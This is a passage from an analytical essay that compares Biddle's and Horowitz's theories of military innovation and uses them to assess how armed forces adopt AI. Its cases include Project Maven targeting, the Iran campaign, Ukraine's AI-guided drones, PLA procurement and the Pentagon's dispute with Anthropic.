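Horowitz and Stephen Rosen reviewed the book in *Evolution or Revolution?*, part of a 2005 roundtable in the Journal of Strategic Studies, and called it "a major contribution to the analysis of military power". Horowitz later helped to run a more direct test. In *What Determines Military Victory?* (Security Studies, 2012), he and Ryan Grauer examined the decisive battles of wars between states, measured how far each side had used the modern system, and compared this with who won. Armies that used the system tended to beat armies that did not, which favored Biddle's theory.

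This fills the largest gap in Biddle's statistics but has two drawbacks. Researchers can identify a war's decisive battle only after they know how the war ended, and a record of wins and defeats leaves out how much the winner lost. China won its campaign around Lang Son in 1979, but Vietnamese resistance helped persuade it not to go on to Hanoi. The loss-exchange ratio captures such differences better. The Soviet Union beat Finland in 1940 but lost more than five men for each Finn it put out of action, while the American ratio in 1991 was below 0.03.

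Other statistical work gives more weight to numbers. *On the Production of Victory* (2002) analyzes battles from 1600 to 1973 and finds that numerical superiority was crucial throughout, though many of those battles predate the firepower that Biddle's theory is about. *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (2013) is a stronger challenge to Biddle, who had said that the usual measures of capability predicted victory no better than a coin flip. It finds that relative military capability is the strongest and most consistent predictor of victory in wars between states.

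Part of the disagreement may come from comparing battles with wars. A long war gives the larger side time to learn and to replace its losses, as the Allies did after 1940. The historian Lawrence Freedman titled his contribution to the 2005 roundtable *A Theory of Battle or a Theory of War?*, and *Military Power* offers a theory of battle. Biddle limits it to fighting for territory on land between fairly capable forces, and says that a militarily weaker but more determined state can win a war. This limit matters for the blitzkrieg analogy because a theory of battle can help explain the six-week campaign in 1940 but not the five years of war that followed.

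### Adoption capacity theory

Biddle explains why some armies fail to master the modern system, but he has no full theory of which armies will master it. Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) addresses that question more directly. It sorts military innovations by two kinds of demand they place on would-be adopters.

The first is financial, and here Horowitz looks at the unit cost of the hardware and whether the technology also has civilian uses. A civilian market usually makes a technology cheaper to adopt, since companies pay for much of the development and the factories. The second is organizational. An innovation is disruptive if a force has to change whom it recruits, how it trains them, which branch has the most prestige and what officers think their job is. Horowitz uses three indicators to judge whether a force can manage this: how narrowly it defines its main task, how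 much it spends on experimentation, and how long it has gone without a shock such as a major defeat. In his view, older organizations accumulate routines and people with a reason to defend them.

The two scales together give different predictions about how an innovation spreads and who benefits.

| Financial cost | Organizational change | Prediction | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Few adopt it, and the first to master it keep a long lead | Carrier warfare |
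| High | Low | Rich, established powers adopt it and tend to stay ahead | Nuclear weapons |
| Low | High | Newer or more flexible organizations gain on established ones | Suicide bombing |
| Low | Low | It spreads quickly and any lead is short | None of the book's main cases |

A country that cannot adopt an innovation can ally itself with a country that has, look for a cheaper counter, or avoid competing. For decades the Soviet navy relied on submarines and missiles to counter American carriers instead of building an equivalent fleet.

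Blitzkrieg falls between the rows of the table, with moderate cost and great organizational disruption. Tanks, trucks and radios drew on civilian industry, and several countries could afford them in quantity. Using them the German way required officers to delegate decisions and branches to work under one commander. Under the theory, flexibility should therefore matter more than money, and a recently defeated army should have an advantage over the victors. Germany's early lead fits the theory, and so does its short duration, because Germany's enemies already had the industry and mainly needed to learn the new methods.

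The theory fits less well elsewhere. Germany reorganized only a small part of its army around the tank, which greatly disrupted the tank divisions but only slightly affected the infantry marching behind them. Britain is a harder case. Kuo describes the interwar British army as quite willing to change but choosing the wrong change, which a theory about the capacity to adopt does little to explain.

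Horowitz does not test the theory on blitzkrieg either, and uses it only as an illustration. The four full cases in his book are carrier warfare, nuclear weapons, the battleship fleets built before the First World War, and suicide bombing. None is about armies fighting on land, so anyone who uses the theory to draw lessons from 1940 is extending it to a kind of war that its main evidence does not cover.

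Biddle and Horowitz also disagree about what happened in 1940. Horowitz sees blitzkrieg as a major innovation that rewarded those who could reorganize around it, while Biddle sees it as a good performance of methods that armies had known for two decades. A general persuaded by Horowitz would ask how much a new technology costs and which parts of the force it disrupts. One persuaded by Biddle would first ask whether the infantry can still use cover and whether the artillery responds to their calls for support.

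### What can be known before a war

Both theories are easier to apply after the fighting than before it. The Dupuy Institute notes that combat modelers usually treat force employment as a constant or leave it out, because they believe they cannot measure its effects. Biddle himself called the record of predictions based on it "poor". He argues that leaving it out is also an assumption, and a worse one, because a model that counts only weapons will overrate a well-equipped army that uses them badly. His argument seems right, though incomplete. Some of the relevant facts can also be observed in advance, such as the share of an army held in reserve or the way it digs in its tanks. It is much harder to observe whether a lieutenant will act without orders under fire, and the British exercises of 1927 show how differently people can interpret the same maneuvers.

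Murray's warning about working backward from a known result also applies here. Michael and Goodwood reduce this risk somewhat, because the standard theories predict the opposite of what happened in each, but Biddle still knew the results when he described how the armies fought.

An analyst can collect most of Horowitz's indicators in peacetime, but they are crude. The Red Army dated only from 1918 and experimented boldly with tanks and deep attacks, so it should have scored well on age and experimentation. Stalin's purges of its officers, which began in 1937, wrecked much of that work before the losses in Finland, and no measure of the army's age would have reflected the damage.

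Case selection is a deeper problem for the analogy. Most studies of military innovation start with changes that worked and then ask who adopted them, so adoption looks wise almost by definition. Horowitz partly avoids this by including those who declined. His chapter on suicide bombing compares younger groups that adopted the method with long-established ones that never did, such as the Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland. This comparison shows who adopts a successful innovation, but it doesn't cover unsuccessful ones. In the late 1950s the US Army reorganized its infantry and airborne divisions into "pentomic" divisions of five battle groups each, designed for a nuclear battlefield, and dropped the design within a few years. The army would have scored well on any measure of willingness to reorganize. Together with Kuo's work on Britain, such cases suggest that decisions about adoption should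 account for the chance of choosing badly, though nobody has a good estimate of it.

Technology may matter more than Biddle allows. A 2005 review of *Military Power* sums up the book as giving force employment "as big a role as" numbers and technology. This is weaker than Biddle's own claim and easier to defend, since his simulation shows force employment and technology working together. By 2017 Defence IQ's *Advanced ISR sensors and their impact on 'Military Power'* was arguing that advances in surveillance since the book appeared called for a partial reassessment. Biddle had already written that his theory would fail if a weapon could reliably find and destroy its targets in any terrain. Cover, concealment and dispersion would then stop protecting anyone, and an army that had mastered them would be nearly as exposed as one that had not. In 2004 he did not expect such a weapon soon.

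## What armed forces have done with AI

Adoption capacity theory deals with complete new ways of fighting, and AI had not produced one when Horowitz first applied the theory to it in 2018. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, he therefore asked three more basic questions: how AI might change fighting, which organizations could absorb it, and how fast it would spread. The answers depend heavily on what the AI is used for.

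Project Maven automates a job that analysts otherwise do by eye, which makes them faster and threatens nobody's career, so Horowitz expected armed forces to adopt such tools fairly easily. A swarm, a large group of cheap drones that coordinate with each other, is harder to accept because it could make a small fleet of expensive aircraft look like a bad investment, and fighter pilots dominate the US Air Force. Automated battle management, in which software helps to direct many units at once, would change whom the services recruit and promote. Horowitz pointed to the X-47B, an experimental drone that could take off from and land on aircraft carriers by itself. The Navy bought a drone that refuels crewed jets instead of an armed successor to the X-47B.

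How quickly AI spreads depends partly on cost. Training an advanced algorithm takes a lot of computing power, but the resulting software is cheap to run and easy to copy. Horowitz compares his commercial scenario to the contest over steel and chemicals in the late nineteenth century. His military-only scenario is based on uses, such as battle management, that have no close civilian equivalent.

By late 2025 Horowitz was arguing mostly from the commercial scenario. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Are We Ready?* that autumn, he said the huge commercial incentives make a single decisive breakthrough unlikely, so a country that falls behind in adoption can still catch up. He graded the Pentagon's pace C+ to B-. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, he worried that American companies would lead in breakthroughs but China would adopt those breakthroughs faster. In 2026, in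 Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, he advised the Pentagon to speed up the uses of AI that had already proved effective.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding also thinks that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it, and calls the opposite belief the "innovation fallacy". But he puts more weight on the wider economy. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Allan Dafoe compare AI with electricity and criticize military scholars for treating AI like an aircraft carrier or a nuclear weapon. They expect the military effects of such technologies to be broad and slow to arrive, and to favor forces that can draw on strong civilian industry. This lesson is harder for a defense ministry to apply than the one from 1940, which was about reorganizing forces, because generals don't control a country's supply of engineers.

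### Maven and the war with Iran

Horowitz's expectation about Maven has held up well. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, quotes figures from an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery. Before Maven, the military processed fewer than 100 targets a day. Image recognition raised this to 1,000, and adding Claude, Anthropic's language model, raised it to 5,000.

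The United States used Maven in its war with Iran and struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. The earlier rate of 1,000 a day was already nearly three times that, so something other than target processing must have limited the average pace of strikes, perhaps the supply of aircraft and munitions. The extra speed could still have mattered on the busiest days.

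Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, writes that the military struggled to turn the bombing into good strategic or even operational results, and compares the count of targets to the counts of sorties and bombs in Vietnam. Such a count also does not show whether the military chose the right targets. An airstrike on a school in Minab killed more than 175 children and teachers and is under formal investigation. Steckler does not say whether AI played any part in the strike.

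The Iran figures therefore support only the claim that a large military can adopt AI quickly when the technology speeds up existing work. They do not show that adoption produced victory, because the campaign did not produce a clear one, and an air force far stronger than Iran's would have hit many targets without Maven.

### The Apache and the Shadow

The American military has had more trouble with drones. In 2023 the Pentagon started the Replicator Initiative and promised thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds, and the units that received them had no new doctrine or organization. Horowitz, who worked at the Pentagon at the time, says he argued for ten times the funding.

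Steckler sorts the barriers to adoption into eight groups: technical problems, cultural inertia, bureaucratic processes, political obstacles, industrial challenges, testing requirements, integration into units, and human oversight. His best example, which he knows firsthand, involves several of these barriers. In 2006 the Army teamed drones with Apache attack helicopters in Iraq, and the commander of the brigade involved says mission success rose from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. In 2014 the Army began pairing Apaches with the Shadow, a reconnaissance drone, largely to replace a scout helicopter it was retiring. It chose the Shadow because it was familiar and an Apache pilot could take control of it.

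The pairing worked badly. The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in wind and rain that the Apache could handle. The pilots already had too much to do and little attention left for troubleshooting a drone. A former Shadow operator recalls that infantry units had valued the aircraft, while aviation units saw it as "just a liability". Some units left their Shadows behind when they went to war. The Army still kept the program until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2021, it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for the squadron's commitment to the pairing.

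On paper this adoption was successful, with new units, years of training and official praise. But the Army had made the drone an assistant to the helicopter, and it had no good way to learn from its crews that the arrangement was failing. Britain's interwar army made nearly the opposite mistake with armored maneuver, expecting too much of the tank on its own. Both armies were willing to change, but neither honestly tested the change it had chosen.

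The comparison between Maven and the Shadow fits Horowitz's theory, but other explanations fit too. Maven is mostly software, while a drone needs an airframe, batteries, a radio link and somebody to repair it. The drone would probably have spread more slowly even in a force that welcomed it.

### Ukraine's drones

The most quoted figure about AI in combat concerns the first-person-view drones that both sides rely on in Ukraine. A pilot steers these small aircraft into a target through a camera feed, but jamming or a hill often cuts the radio link just before impact. With AI guidance, the pilot chooses a target and the software flies the last 100 to 1,000 meters. In CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025), Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, writes that this raises the share of drones that successfully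 engage their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent.

Bondar says several interviewees from Ukrainian military organizations and companies agreed on these numbers. Their agreement is weaker evidence than a count of missions would be, and some of those companies sell the systems. The starting figure is for ordinary pilots. Highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time without AI, so for them the improvement is closer to a doubling. A strike counts as a success if it lands within a "reasonable radius", so it will probably hit a tank but may miss the weak spot where a hit would destroy it.

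It is also unclear whether the two groups of drones flew comparable missions. Of the nearly two million drones Ukraine ordered in 2024, only about 10,000 definitely had AI guidance, and units may have saved them for particular targets. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025) reports that frontline commanders described mixed results while developers advertised hit rates of 80 percent. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that both Ukraine and Russia struggled with such systems in 2025.

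The technology has spread a good deal since Bondar wrote. According to Trench Art, AI guidance came into large-scale use on small Ukrainian drones in 2025 and on longer-range ones in 2026. But human skill is still valuable. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, and Steckler says people still outperform the fully autonomous systems available.

The way Ukraine developed its drone guidance is better evidence for the analogy than the hit rate is. Most of the guidance software started as free, publicly available models. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025) describes how the government set common labels for battlefield images and collected them in Delta, the military's shared information system. Companies can train their models on this data, but only on government computers. Ukraine gained by organizing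 around technology it had not invented. But this also gave it a store of combat data that no rival can download, so access to the technology soon became unequal.

None of this shows that AI guidance wins wars. Russia has drones with similar functions, and neither army has used them to achieve anything like the German breakthrough of 1940. To isolate the effect of the guidance, a researcher would need to compare similar units with and without it, and track territory gained or lost and casualties as well as hits. The drones also do not meet Biddle's condition for a weapon that would overturn his theory. A person usually still has to find the target, and both armies hide from drones with decoys, smokescreens and cloaks that mask body heat.

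### China's armed forces

Purchasing records suggest that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), are seriously interested in AI. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026) draws on thousands of PLA procurement requests and finds that the PLA favors prototypes and short timelines. In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives published a report that cites records of the PLA seeking servers to run the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system. ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) lists other uses from the same report, including cyberattack training and medical records. China has also shown a truck-launched drone swarm called Atlas. Liang's *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (2026), published in a state newspaper, quotes a state-owned electronics company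 as saying that such swarms are moving from trials to large-scale use, though the company has an obvious interest in saying so.

Requests and demonstrations show what the PLA wants, but it is much harder to tell how well its units would fight with these systems. The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war's latest drone tactics?* (2026) calls China's study of the war in Ukraine the most systematic by any outside power, but notes that learning from someone else's war has limits. Analysts told The Star that individual brigades trying out defenses against drones may be duplicating each other's work.

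The PLA's main organizational problem is delegation, which was important to German methods in 1940. Writers in the military's newspaper have argued that drone warfare moves too fast for China's chain of command, and have pointed to Ukraine's Delta system as an alternative. American analysts cited in DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) doubt that the Communist Party will let officers decide for themselves.

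AI might allow the party to avoid that choice. Chinese planners hope for a "command brain" that would help direct operations, and NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* suggests that it could appeal to leaders worried about disloyal generals. Horowitz likewise expects autocracies to be more tempted to use AI to remove people from decisions. A working command brain would weaken the blitzkrieg analogy, because an army could then act quickly without trusting its junior officers. NBR reports that poor data, unreliable software and a shortage of talent are still obstacles.

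### Reorganize now or wait

Morgan Plummer, a former Army officer and Pentagon official, argues in *The Case for Caution* (2025) that the American military should not reorganize around AI yet. He thinks the services tend to redesign themselves around technologies that then disappoint. His main example is the Army's pentomic division, which was designed around tactical nuclear weapons. Those weapons proved politically unusable, which left the Army with battle groups too small for long combat and command posts too scattered to direct them. Plummer writes that the experiment took nearly a decade and left the Army less ready for the missions it actually had. In the early 2000s the Army tried again with Future Combat Systems, a plan for automated and unmanned formations, and lost tens of billions of dollars when the technology did not mature.

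Plummer would use AI now for intelligence, logistics, training and administration. For combat, Plummer's priorities are replacing the Pentagon's outdated computer systems, having independent teams try to break any AI that helps select or strike targets, and running field experiments. Plummer would delay larger changes until users trust the tools. Some of the evidence cited for waiting predates the current generation of models, including a test in which marines approached an AI sensor unnoticed inside a cardboard box.

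Steckler replies, in effect, that the wait could last until a war starts. War would remove many political and bureaucratic obstacles. Ukraine, for example, cut its approval time for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. But war would not supply motors and batteries that American factories don't make, or give soldiers years of practice. Even proven equipment takes time to absorb. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine, the first arrived in August 2024, and several more months passed before Ukraine could fly them consistently. The United States had two years to prepare before it entered the Second World War, and may not have that long before its next war.

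The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both call for more experiments and tougher testing, and Steckler criticizes the Pentagon's 2025 decision to cut its testing office's staff by nearly 74 percent. They differ over how much of the force should change before there is evidence that the changes work. The German army of 1940 suggests a middle course, since it reorganized only a small part of itself around the tank. A few permanent units built around drones and AI would give the military practical experience, and if they failed as badly as the pentomic division, most of the Army would still be able to fight. This works only if the units can report failure, which the Apache crews could not easily do.

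### How AI differs from the tank

Unlike the tank, which is one kind of machine that an army can design a division around, AI is a general-purpose technology. Horowitz told ChinaTalk that people looking for the AI equivalent of a stealth bomber are "missing the point". A country can adopt one use of AI well and another badly, as the American record with Maven and drones shows, so it makes little sense to ask which country adopts "AI" best. The analogy works better for a single use, such as drone guidance, because one can at least say what an army would have to change.

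AI also changes much faster than tanks did. Tanks improved a great deal between the wars, but German officers had more than a decade to develop their methods and could train on one model for years. Ukrainian engineers have to keep retraining their software as the Russians change their camouflage and decoys. Armies can be slow to make even simple changes, and the US Army took twelve years to replace its fitness test. For AI, a single well-judged reorganization may matter less than the ability to keep making small ones, and the history of the tank offers little guidance on this.

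The role of private companies may be the largest difference between adopting tanks and adopting AI. A government that bought a tank could use it as it liked, but having an AI developer at home does not guarantee that a country's armed forces can use its models. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, although a California court had ruled against a parallel designation in August. OpenAI and Google DeepMind faced criticism and resignations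 after they signed Pentagon contracts without the limits that Anthropic wanted.

Rivals can get much of the technology without the developers' permission. Several leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and the PLA has tried such models on isolated networks where no company can monitor or block their use. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) reports that American companies are also adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap and work well. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Chinese researchers used OpenAI and Anthropic models to help train other models.

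This supports the analogy's assumption of roughly equal access, at least for software. Access to hardware is less equal, so an army could have excellent doctrine for drones and still run out of them. The PLA still wants advanced American-designed chips, and Russia gets the Nvidia processors for its drones through gray markets. The United States has trouble getting cheap parts because its rules restrict Chinese components in weapons. One manufacturer told Steckler that building drones with other parts is "literally 100 times more expensive".

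Unlike the tank, AI may also be able to help with its own adoption. Horowitz suggests that language models could help design supply chains and handle acquisition paperwork, and sees large savings in the military's back office. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, might do more. In Ukraine, fitting new software to each type of drone takes hours of engineering, and agents that write code could plausibly do part of that. Steckler is doubtful about giving agents high-stakes work because their accuracy and consistency remain uneven. Some barriers would remain even if the agents were excellent. In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting the Houthis off Yemen, the captain of an American warship put off installing an AI software update that was ready, because the captain was unsure about using it in combat.
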